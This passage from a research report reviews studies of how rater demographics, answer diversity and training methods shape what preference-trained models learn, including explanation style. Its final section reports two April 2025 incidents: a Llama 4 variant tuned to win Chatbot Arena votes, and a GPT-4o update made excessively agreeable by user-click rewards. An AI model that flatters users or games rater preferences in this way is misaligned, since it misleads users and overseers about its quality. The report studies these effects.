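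The preference between prose and lists varied with raters' age, education and gender, but not significantly with their country. Country did affect how raters judged free-flowing prose against an outline or a formal template when users asked for a draft, such as a letter. It also mattered for advice that favours traditional, cautious choices and respects authority, and for advice to prepare gradually before acting. Education affected how raters judged practical suggestions against ethical or systemic critiques. The strongest result for politics concerned cultural or spiritual reflections offered in place of practical details.

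This is the most direct evidence from these datasets that a pool's makeup affects which styles it rewards. But the published table contains only p-values, without the size of any difference or its direction, such as whether older raters like lists more or less than younger ones. In a dataset this large, even a tiny difference can produce a very small p-value, so a developer deciding whom to recruit would need to know the size.

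The p-values may also exaggerate the evidence. The regressions, as Movva and colleagues describe them, include no term for individual raters, although each rater made many choices and individuals differed greatly. A few prolific raters with strong tastes could therefore make their whole group look different. Raters also did not all judge responses to the same prompts, since they wrote many of the prompts themselves. In PRISM, older participants talked about travel and elections more than younger ones did, and a list suits an itinerary better than it suits an answer about an election. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated, and repeating the test on those alone would remove the problem of differing prompts.

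The results for country are also limited because the researchers analysed only English conversations. If most raters in France, Italy and Brazil worked in their own languages, the comparison may be largely between Americans and Indians. In the final version of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences may be specific to a language or culture. Community Alignment contains the data for a better test. Even without the prompts that raters had not written themselves, it has 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil, according to *PLURAL* (2026), a paper about a newer international dataset.

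In a survey separate from the dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured how much preferences differed between the five countries, using a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each. Participants saw everyday prompts with four short answers each and picked the one they liked best. Three answers expressed different values, and the fourth was what Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote by default. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Picking at random would have given 25%.

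So a typical chatbot answer appealed much more to Americans than to Indians, even though the choices were essentially the same. The reason is less clear. Translation from English may have made some answers less natural, though half of the Indian participants read them in English. More participants in some countries may have clicked without reading, which would also pull the figure towards 25%. Different values are a less likely reason, because when the researchers set aside choices of the default answer, the balance between traditional and secular answers, and between security and self-expression, was similar in all five countries. People within each country varied widely.

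Individual raters also varied widely in their taste for lists. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate preference for each rater, using the coefficient b from the regression. The coefficient for prose over lists averaged −0.37, with negative values indicating a preference for lists. Its standard deviation was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. If preferences follow a bell curve, about 19% of raters prefer prose, since zero lies 0.88 standard deviations above the average. The paper's own estimate is 18%. By the same calculation, only about 4% would prefer an ethical or systemic critique to practical suggestions.

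The 18% is an estimate from a statistical model. If it is roughly right, ordinary preference training would give nearly a fifth of this pool a format they like less. Recruiting different raters would help only if the groups' averages differ substantially, and the table of p-values doesn't show whether they do.

### Raters can reward only what they are shown

A preference can affect training only if the answers raters choose between differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces four secular answers, a rater who wanted a faith-based one has to pick a secular one anyway, and the dataset won't record that preference.

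The researchers collected sets of four answers to everyday prompts from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasized economic or physical security. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Making a model's word choices more random was not a reliable substitute.

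Zhang and colleagues then tested how this affects training. They replaced the human raters with GPT-4o, which always chose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition. Three versions of the data used the same PRISM prompts and differed only in the available answers: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, or answers Llama gave when asked for diverse values. The researchers trained two Llama models on GPT-4o's choices, using DPO and other methods.

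Models trained on either of the first two sets of answers expressed the chosen value more than the original models did only about half the time, as expected by chance. Models trained on the deliberately diverse answers did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the exact figures depend on how it interprets tradition, but the comparison isolates the effect of the answers unusually well. A rater with a perfectly consistent preference had almost no influence on the model until the answers differed enough for it to choose between them.

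This means that two very different rater pools could train nearly identical models if all the answers they chose from gave explanations in the same way. It also limits how much raters can encourage faithfulness. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with the forbidden maths book, the model admitted using the book in 2.7% of cases. If that chance were the same for every problem, four independent answers would include at least one admission only about 10% of the time. For the other 90% of problems, even a rater who valued honesty above all else would have had no honest answer to choose.

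Raters can also show no preference for a trait when the answers do vary in it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether Community Alignment's raters favoured answers that agreed with the user. In 9,432 English comparisons, the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user equally 68% of the time. The chosen answer agreed more in 16.5% of comparisons and less in 15.7%. In the roughly 3,000 comparisons where the answers differed, then, raters picked the one that agreed more 51% of the time, which shows almost no preference for agreement.

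### Relabelling choices and personalizing style

Once developers know what a pool of raters rewards, they can override its preferences. Movva and colleagues tried this with Chatbot Arena, where answers lost 31 points for refusing a request. Many of the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, but users had voted for the model that complied. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a small reward model on the corrected data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to identify the best of several answers.

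On the safety problems, accuracy rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other problems, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly. Swapping a small number of votes was therefore enough to reverse a harmful preference, at least in the reward model, but the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

Relabelling replaces the raters' judgement with the developer's, which is easier to justify for toxic content than for style. It would also be harder to apply to confidence in explanations. A developer can recognize a toxic answer by reading it, but to correct a vote for a confident explanation over a hedged one, they would need to know whether the confidence was warranted.

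When raters differ in taste, the other remedy is to stop averaging their preferences. Movva and colleagues first fitted a general model of preferences to Community Alignment raters who had made relatively few choices. They then adjusted only the model's weight on prose versus lists for each of the more active raters, using one to 16 of that rater's conversations. Using 16 conversations improved predictions of the rater's remaining choices by up to 1.1% on AUC, a standard measure of accuracy. When only a few conversations were available, picking those with the sharpest contrast between prose and lists worked better than picking at random.

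The gain is small, partly because only 16% of pairs differed noticeably in this respect. Methods that personalize everything may predict choices better, but they can also learn a user's politics and repeat them back. Adjusting only selected features lets a developer give someone paragraphs instead of bullet points without tailoring the opinions in them. The same restriction could let users choose the format of an explanation without changing its reasons, but the experiment only predicted people's choices and did not test whether a chatbot's reasons would stay the same.

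## Models trained on the ratings of different social groups

Comparing groups of raters within one dataset can show that they prefer different answers, but not whether models trained on their choices would behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* by training separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black people. Their 1,095 participants lived in the United States or Germany. Each rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

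The prompts concerned gender, and some came from collections designed to provoke harmful answers. Wizard-Vicuna 7B Uncensored, an open model without safety filtering, wrote the answers. For some of them, the researchers told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. The answers therefore varied a good deal, which Zhang and colleagues had found essential for raters to influence a model. A few were explanations, though poor ones. Asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", the model accepted the premise and blamed their upbringing and education. Participants judged how toxic or helpful such an answer was, but not whether it was a good explanation.

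### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each characteristic on the ratings while holding the others constant. The percentages they report, such as men rating answers 18% less toxic than women did, are changes in odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, a comparable man's chance would be 45%. If a White participant had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a comparable Black participant's chance would be 59%. If a liberal had a 50% chance of doing so, a comparable conservative's chance would be 56%.

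Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Helpfulness, which the researchers defined to participants as clarity, completeness and relevance, is the closest of the five to what a rater looks for in an explanation. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly by gender, politics or ethnicity. The only clear difference was that people aged 51 to 60 gave lower ratings than the youngest group. People over 60 did not, but there were only 46 of them.

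### How the models differed

For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used DPO to train one model on each set. They did this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present (1) or absent (0).

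| Comparison | Quality | Which group gave higher ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Women | Women's model 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals' model 0.049 higher |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | Black raters | White raters' model 0.046 higher |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the second row, the judge found emotional awareness in about five more answers per hundred from the liberals' model than from the conservatives'.

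That is a small difference, but training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 over the untrained model. The gap between the liberals' and conservatives' models was more than half that gain. For toxicity, training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by about 0.24, and the gap between the women's and men's models was about a seventh of that.

The groups' influence seemed limited to the quality they had rated. The women's and men's models did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and neither of the other two pairs differed significantly in toxicity. But training on ratings of either quality changed both. Models trained on everyone's toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, almost as much as models trained on ratings of emotional awareness, which also became about 0.15 less toxic. Training might likewise change how faithful a model's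 explanations are, even if nobody rates faithfulness, but Ali and colleagues did not measure this.

### Why higher ratings did not produce higher scores

Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This apparent contradiction in the table is partly explained by how the ratings became training data. According to the paper's appendix, the answer in each pair that participants had rated higher on the quality in question was the chosen one, and the other was the rejected one. (For toxicity the order must have been reversed, since training made the models less toxic.) DPO then trained the models only on which answer was better.

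Suppose that a rating is the sum of three parts:

rating = g + h + q

Here g is how generous the rater's group is, h is how much more or less generous this rater is than the group, and q is how good the group thinks this answer is. When two answers from the same group's ratings form a pair, g is the same for both and cancels. If liberals rate two answers 2 and 4 and conservatives rate them 3 and 5, the conservatives' average is a point higher, but both groups produce the same training pair. The models can differ only if the groups disagree about which answers are better, and we can't tell that from average ratings. Strictness alone also could not have made the model trained on women's ratings less toxic, though that result looks more natural because women were the stricter raters.

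Generosity can matter in one way, by producing more ties at the top of the five-point scale. If a rater gives both answers a 5, a model can't learn from that pair which answer is better. Treating each rating as simply agree or disagree gives an estimate of the effect's likely size. If White raters called half of the answers emotionally aware, two randomly chosen ratings would differ 50% of the time for White raters and 48% for Black raters. If White raters called 80% of the answers aware, the figures would be 32% and 25%. Generous groups would therefore lose an appreciable number of pairs only if raters approved of most answers. The paper does not report how many pairs each group's ratings produced.

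Different people nearly always rated the two answers in a pair, so the individual part, h, rarely cancels. Each participant saw five answers drawn at random from a pool of more than 1,700. With at most five answers to any one prompt, the chance that a participant saw two answers to the same prompt was about 2%. Some of the preferences in the data must therefore reflect which rater was in a more generous mood, not which answer was better liked. Ordinary preference training avoids this problem because the same rater reads both answers.

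Another possible reason is that the groups and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had different ideas of emotional awareness. Participants read that it meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, a definition that leaves room for interpretation. About a fifth of the answers rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic. In one of the paper's examples, a user raged about a man who had killed a little girl, and the model replied with fantasies of violent revenge. One rater might credit the reply for sharing the user's anger, while another might find no emotional awareness in it. If Black or conservative raters recognized emotional awareness in answers where GPT-4o-mini did not, a model that learned their standard well would score lower as a result.

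Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, which assumes that the standard used by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is right. They checked the judge against two human experts, who agreed with it 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers. This is reasonable evidence that the scores are not arbitrary. But the groups disagree about what counts as emotional awareness, and a check against two experts can't settle which group is right. Asking Black and White raters to judge both models' answers would have been more informative. If each group had preferred the model trained on its own ratings, that would have shown that the training worked for both.

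### Whether the groups caused the differences

People within each group disagreed a lot too. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. If gender were the main source of disagreement, women would agree with each other much more. Across the whole dataset, people who rated the same answer gave it different ratings about 85% of the time.

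With so much variation within each group, it matters which members supplied the ratings. There were 138 Black participants, so the model for that group was trained on at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The 748 White participants gave 3,740 ratings, but the researchers used only as many as they had from Black participants. A different selection of White raters might have produced a noticeably different model.

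Using seven starting models shows that the result does not depend on one particular model, but it does not remove this uncertainty. Each comparison appears to have used the same two sets of ratings for all seven, so any accident in choosing the raters would affect every model. The White participants gave enough ratings to fill five separate sets of 690. Training a model on each set would have shown how much models differ when the raters' ethnicity is the same, and whether 0.046 is larger than that difference. None of the paper's four experiments makes this comparison.

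The groups may also have differed in ways other than the characteristic that defined them. The paper describes matching them by number of ratings but not by country, age or anything else. There were more White participants than Americans, so at least 178 White participants must have lived in Germany and read the answers in machine translation. If most of the Black participants were American, comparing White and Black raters partly meant comparing people who read German with people who read English. Country made no significant difference to average ratings, but as with generosity, groups with equal averages can still have different preferences.

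The starting models either lacked the normal safety training or had its effects removed, so their answers probably varied more in toxicity than a commercial chatbot's would, leaving more room for the raters' preferences to have an effect. Two of the seven scored about 24% and 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is what guessing would achieve. The choice of raters made no consistent difference to scores on that test. Averaged over the seven models, the versions trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 0.1 percentage points, those trained on White and Black raters' ratings by 0.2, and those trained on women's and men's ratings by 0.8, and the direction varied from model to model.

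The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that a rater pool's makeup can affect a trained model, because it changed the raters and kept the method the same. But it concerns tone more than explanation. A model that acknowledges the user's feelings may well explain things differently, perhaps with more reassurance and less detail, but Ali and colleagues did not examine length, confidence, technical language or the kinds of causes the models cited.

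### What to do when raters disagree

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. They trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings and changed only how they combined different people's ratings of the same answer. The second column of the table is calculated from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

| Method | Ratings left to train on | Change in toxicity |
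|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than keeping only the most common one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information, and that majority voting suppresses minority views and weakens training.

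The amount of training data is a simpler explanation for part of this. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many ratings as any method that reduces each answer to one rating, and about 20 times as many as requiring unanimity. The poor result for unanimous answers may have nothing to do with minority views, since 260 ratings are very few to train on.

The number of ratings cannot be the full explanation, because averaging left a third as many ratings and did almost as well as keeping them all. But this result also counts against the researchers' own explanation, because an average hides disagreement just as a majority vote does. If one person strongly agrees that an answer is toxic and another strongly disagrees, the average is neutral, and the training data doesn't show that they differed.

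Averaging keeps some information from every rater, which majority voting often could not do because answers had only 3.1 raters on average and the scale had five points. When two raters disagreed, or three gave three different ratings, no rating was the most common, and the researchers broke the tie at random. The result was then one person's opinion, which would explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single rating. Majority voting might have done much better with 50 raters per answer or only two options.

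Combining ratings carelessly can affect a model more than the choice of raters. Models trained on every rating differed in toxicity from models trained on only the most common one by 0.084, more than twice the difference between the women's and men's models. The training algorithm had an even larger effect. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, which rewards answers that score above the average of several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by only 0.020. Two companies with identical rater pools could easily end up with models that differ more than the women's and men's models did.

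### American and British raters

A much smaller experiment looked directly at writing style. *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, a forum post by one of two collaborators at Stanford, describes their test of whether a model picks up its raters' cultural habits from supposedly neutral data. They used the ratings in PRISM to train separate models for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each model learned from about 600 pairs of answers, taken only from conversations in which participants could talk about whatever they liked, to limit the role of values and controversies. The starting model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards.

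The American and British models then answered 30 neutral prompts several times each, giving 150 American and 140 British answers. The collaborators measured 22 features of style, such as length, punctuation, hedging and vocabulary range. Only three differed reliably. The American model used more colons and a wider vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three differences were small, and with 22 features one would expect about one such result by chance.

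They also trained a simple classifier to tell from these features which model had written an answer. It was right 52.7% of the time, with a margin of error of nearly ten points. Guessing "American" every time would have been right 51.7% of the time, because there were slightly more American answers.

The models' opinions did not follow their raters' countries either. On international survey questions, all four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. The Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries slightly worse than they matched the others on average, though no country's result was distinguishable from zero.

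American and British raters may still teach models different styles. Six hundred pairs may have been too few to change the model much. PRISM's answers were too short to show much explanatory style, and the models that wrote them differed greatly in quality. Most people in both countries therefore probably chose the more competent answer, so the two sets of training data may have been largely alike. The 22 features also could not measure whether an explanation cites character or circumstances, or whether it gives a real reason.

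The result is evidence only against a large and obvious difference in surface style, in one very small model trained on these data. According to the post, there is "plenty" of room for confounders and random noise, which applies as much to the three differences as to the lack of others. Comparing American and British raters is also a poor way to find a cultural effect, since they share a language and most theories about culture and reasoning group them together.

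### Ratings by native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) chose raters from cultures that differ more. They collected 3,490 questions on topics such as food, manners and proverbs, mostly about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture. Native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 on how well each suited the culture. The researchers then paired the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers to each question and used the pairs to train four open models of seven to nine billion parameters.

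The raters agreed far more than those in Ali and colleagues' experiment, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. But the answers came from both weak and strong models, so some were plainly better than others, and the researchers deliberately left out highly sensitive and controversial questions. The high agreement therefore doesn't mean that members of one culture think alike about everything.

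Training with DPO on the native speakers' ratings raised the models' scores in all three cultures, by an average of 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. It usually did better than training on general-purpose preference data, even though some of those datasets were many times larger. The general datasets differed in their questions and answers as well as their judgements, so the comparison doesn't prove that native raters matter. A model trained on questions about Chinese etiquette may improve at Chinese etiquette whoever did the rating.

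Guo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the ratings by also training the models on the same questions with MAPO, a method that takes its preferences from the model itself instead of from people. Averaged over the four models and three cultures, MAPO raised scores by 0.27 points, about 70% of the gain from native speakers' ratings. In three of the 12 cases, it did better than DPO on those ratings. Native speakers' judgement may therefore have added something, but most of the improvement did not require it. The comparison is still imperfect because MAPO is a different training method.

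The scores also measure knowledge more than style. GPT-4o judged how closely each answer matched a human reference answer, so a model could score higher by getting the meaning of a proverb right without explaining it in a more Chinese or Japanese way. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would have to show the same answers to people from different cultures, train a model on each group's choices and compare how the models explain things. Ali and colleagues' design does this for social groups, and CARE's questions and answers could be used to do the same for cultures.

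## Models trained to explain like one particular annotator

People in the same social group often disagree about an answer, so a model trained on a group's ratings learns a mixture of individual tastes. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked whether individuals have their own explanation habits, and whether a language model can be trained to pick up one person's habits.

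Training a model to explain like one particular annotator requires data in which the same few people have explained many judgements. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral"). The annotators wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. They were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics, a much narrower pool than any in the commercial datasets. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) released a similar dataset in which four annotators scored 500 pairs of Quora questions from −5 to 5 on whether they were paraphrases, and gave short reasons for their scores.

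### Personal habits of explanation

The VariErr annotators had noticeably different writing styles. Annotator 0 gave the longest explanations and often pointed to what the context did or did not mention. Annotator 1 tended to write that something was "not clear". Annotator 2 favoured words such as "could" and "maybe", and Annotator 3 sometimes wrote only "irrelevant".

To check whether such differences were more than chance, Chen and colleagues measured 20 features of each explanation, including its length, its use of quotation and how many words it reused from the sentences. On average, the annotator's identity accounted for 3.9% of the variation in a feature. The researchers then shuffled the annotators' names among the explanations of each sentence pair 5,000 times, which broke the link between annotators and their habits without changing the content. The average fell to 0.6%, and at most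 one shuffle matched the real figure. The annotators therefore did have distinct habits, but these had only a small effect on any one explanation.

Chen and colleagues found the same thing with a classifier. They converted each label and its explanation into one embedding, and the corresponding sentence pair into another. To remove some of the subject matter, they subtracted the part of the first embedding that pointed in the same direction as the second. They trained the classifier to recognize the annotators from 250 items and tested it on the other 250, using either single embeddings or averages of several from the same person. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

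| Explanations averaged | Annotator identified, VariErr | Annotator identified, paraphrase data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100% |

Averaging helps because the annotator's habit stays the same while the subject changes from item to item. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a habit, h, and some content, c. The average of m embeddings is then h plus the average of their contents. If the contents point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With 50 explanations, it is about a seventh the size of a single explanation's content, while h is unchanged.

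The 96% figure overstates how distinctive the explanations are, because the embeddings also contained the labels. Annotator 2 chose "neutral" nearly 60% of the time and Annotator 3 44%, a difference that would show up in an average of 50 examples. But a classifier that used only the 20 features of the explanations still identified the right annotator from a single example half the time.

Annotators also differ in the reasoning they use, as well as in their wording. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations by the kind of reasoning they expressed. Annotator 0 appealed to missing information in 44% of explanations and to inferences from general knowledge in 14%, whereas Annotator 2 used such inferences in 30%. Missing information is mostly a reason for choosing "neutral", but Annotator 2 chose that label more often, so label choice can't explain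 Annotator 0's frequent appeals to missing information. Among four crowdworkers who judged the same items in another dataset, the share of explanations that relied on inferences from general knowledge ranged from 16% to 54%.

### Imitation, then preference training

Chen and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), with a separate version of each for every annotator. Each version first learned by imitation: training raised the probability of the labels and explanations its annotator had written, about 250 to 280 for VariErr.

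The researchers then used DPO in a form they call cross-annotator preference optimization. The chosen answer was the target annotator's, and the rejected answer was another annotator's for the same sentence pair. In VariErr, both answers had to give the same label. The rejected explanation was meant to be less like the target annotator's, not worse.

Requiring the same label matters because of how DPO works. The model writes its label before its explanation, so the probability of a whole answer splits into two parts:

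log π(answer) = log π(label) + log π(explanation, given the label)

DPO compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. If both have the same label, the label terms cancel and only the explanations affect the loss. The training objective therefore doesn't reward the model for changing its labels, though they can still shift because the same network produces both labels and explanations.

The table gives Qwen3's results on 100 new VariErr pairs, with one answer per pair in the style of each annotator. "Classifier confidence" is the average probability that a classifier assigned to the intended annotator, given groups of 20 answers. "Judge accuracy" is how often another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched a single answer to the intended annotator by comparing it with the four annotators' own answers. Chance is about 0.25 for both.

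| Version of Qwen3 | Same label as the annotator | Classifier confidence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given only the annotator's number | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Untrained, given 50 examples and a written profile | 54.5% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| After imitation | 63.8% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| After imitation and DPO | 62.7% | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Imitation produced about 96% of the total rise in classifier confidence and about two-thirds of the rise in judge accuracy. DPO added little. The judge attributed 11 more of the 400 answers correctly after DPO than before, and when the researchers resampled the test items, the plausible ranges for the two versions overlapped heavily. DPO did raise both measures for both models on both datasets, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The statistical evidence for the gains was stronger on the paraphrase data, but the chosen and rejected answers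 there could also differ by a point in their scores, so the gains may not come from the explanations alone.

In one of the paper's examples, the first sentence calls a man "a bad lot" and the second calls him dishonest. The annotator reasoned that bad people may be honest or dishonest. After imitation, the model wrote that the man could be dishonest but could also be a good person, which misses the point because the first sentence already says he is bad. After DPO, it wrote that he is a bad lot but might be either honest or dishonest. Both explanations support the label "neutral", but only the second gives the annotator's reason.

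An example chosen by the researchers can't show how common such improvements are. Two readers checked 50 items by hand, judging whether each explanation made sense as something the target annotator might write. One accepted 45.5% of the explanations after DPO and 43.5% after imitation alone, and the other accepted 46% and 45.5%. With 200 explanations per method, the first reader accepted four more after DPO and the second accepted one more. Chen and colleagues stress that both readers ranked the methods in the same order, but differences this small are little evidence that one method is better.

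Together, the results make it likely that preference training can teach a model a person's way of explaining even when the answer stays the same. They don't show that it does so efficiently, at least with a few hundred examples and models of this size.

### Exaggerated habits

A model trained by imitation does best when it matches the annotator's own frequencies. DPO instead rewards whatever separates the annotator from other people, and its loss keeps falling as the separation grows.

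In an invented example, Annotator 2 writes "maybe" in 40% of explanations and the other annotators write it in 10%. A model that imitated Annotator 2 perfectly would write "maybe" 40% of the time. DPO would give a different result. If Annotator 2's explanations were paired at random with the others' and always marked as chosen, only the chosen explanation would contain the word in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. When just one explanation in a pair contained "maybe", it would therefore be the chosen one six times out of seven. At β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, ideal DPO would multiply the odds of writing "maybe" by six to the tenth power, or about 60 million. The model would write it practically every time, which would make it easier to recognize as Annotator 2 than Annotator 2 is.

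Actual training stopped far short of this, since it passed over the pairs only once and in very small steps. Chen and colleagues looked for exaggeration with an imitation score:

score = (m − o) / (h − o)

Here m is the classifier's confidence that answers generated for an annotator are that annotator's, h is its confidence in the annotator's real answers, and o is its confidence in answers generated for the other annotators. A score of 1 means the model is as recognizable as the person, and a higher score means the model is more recognizable. In the main experiments, average scores after DPO ranged from 0.89 to 0.995. They exceeded 1 only in variants that let the chosen and rejected answers differ more in label or score, and the highest was 1.008.

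An excess of less than 1% is within the uncertainty of the measurement, so these scores are a warning sign at most. Chen and colleagues say that scores above 1 should not count as better or more authentic imitation. Stronger evidence comes from Llama on the paraphrase data. DPO made the model easier to identify, raising the classifier's confidence from 0.963 to 0.985, but the mismatch between the model's style and the annotators', averaged over the 20 features, grew by 59%. In some settings DPO also overcorrected the length of explanations, making them shorter or longer than the annotators' own.

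Commercial preference training, which also magnifies slight leans among raters, could exaggerate habits in the same way.

### From one annotator to a rater pool

Chen and colleagues treated each annotator's own explanation as the one that annotator preferred. This was an assumption, since the annotators in this experiment never chose between explanations, and people do not always stand by what they wrote. At least a month after writing their explanations, the VariErr annotators judged all of them anonymously, including their own, and did not approve 11% of their own.

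Those later judgements are closer to what raters do, and they suggest that taste may be personal too. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found evidence that some pairs of annotators approved each other's explanations more readily than other pairs did, even after allowing for how lenient each judge was. Chen and colleagues trained on the written explanations rather than on these judgements. A closer test of preference training would train on pairs of explanations for the same label, one that an annotator approved and one that the same annotator rejected.

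Ordinary training also combines many people's choices, and Plank notes in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that preference datasets routinely collapse several people's annotations into a single label. Chen and colleagues instead train Annotator 0's model to prefer Annotator 0's explanation over Annotator 1's, and train Annotator 1's model on the same pair with the preference reversed. If one model learned from both versions without being told whose preference each represented, the preferences would cancel out and DPO would leave the model where it started. An annotator's personal habit survives pooling only if other annotators share it or if that annotator supplies an outsized share of the choices, as a few contractors did for WebGPT.

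Telling the model whose habits to follow may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 to imitate all four VariErr annotators' explanations, with each annotator's number in the prompt. Classifier confidence reached only 0.31, compared with 0.85 for the separate versions. This is a problem for developers who want one model to serve many tastes, although a larger model might make better use of the annotator numbers.

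None of this shows where the habits come from. Leonardelli and colleagues' release includes the gender, age, nationality and education of the annotators in both datasets, but Chen and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to demographics, education or psychology. They could hardly separate these causes with only four people per dataset, since any two annotators differ in many ways at once. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which also covers generating explanations in the manner of particular annotators, uses VariErr too, so much of the evidence concerns the same four people. Their explanations do show that people with similar training can explain the same judgements in recognizably different ways. A developer who compares a handful of raters from each of two countries could therefore mistake personal habits for national ones.

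Chen and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it keeps to the annotator's reasoning. In this report, a faithful explanation is one that describes the model's own computation, which the experiment did not test. Even if an annotator described their own thinking perfectly, a model could copy that description without describing its own computation. The model also produced its label before its explanation, which is another reason to doubt that the explanation describes how it chose the label.

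The separate versions would make it possible to test whether their explanations are faithful. Suppose two versions label a pair "neutral", but one cites missing information and the other cites general knowledge. If both explanations are faithful, adding a sentence that contradicts the general knowledge should change the label more often for the version that cited it. If both labels change equally often, training has probably taught the versions to write different explanations without making them choose labels for different reasons.

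## Users as raters: Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the experiments described so far, researchers recruited the raters and told them what to judge. Users who rate a chatbot's answers are volunteers, and they usually judge replies to questions they wrote themselves. Two incidents in April 2025 showed how a model can change when a developer optimizes it for such raters. Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick with the score of a special version tuned to appeal to voters on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the update had made the model too agreeable. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards used in training.

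### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) write a prompt and vote between two models' answers before seeing the models' names. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison quotes, gave an "experimental chat version" of Maverick a score of 1417 there, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed this was the model Meta had released, then noticed that the released one did not write the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

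LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Llama 4, in which the model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also announced changes to its own policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule had forbidden customized versions and that the model's full name included "Experimental".

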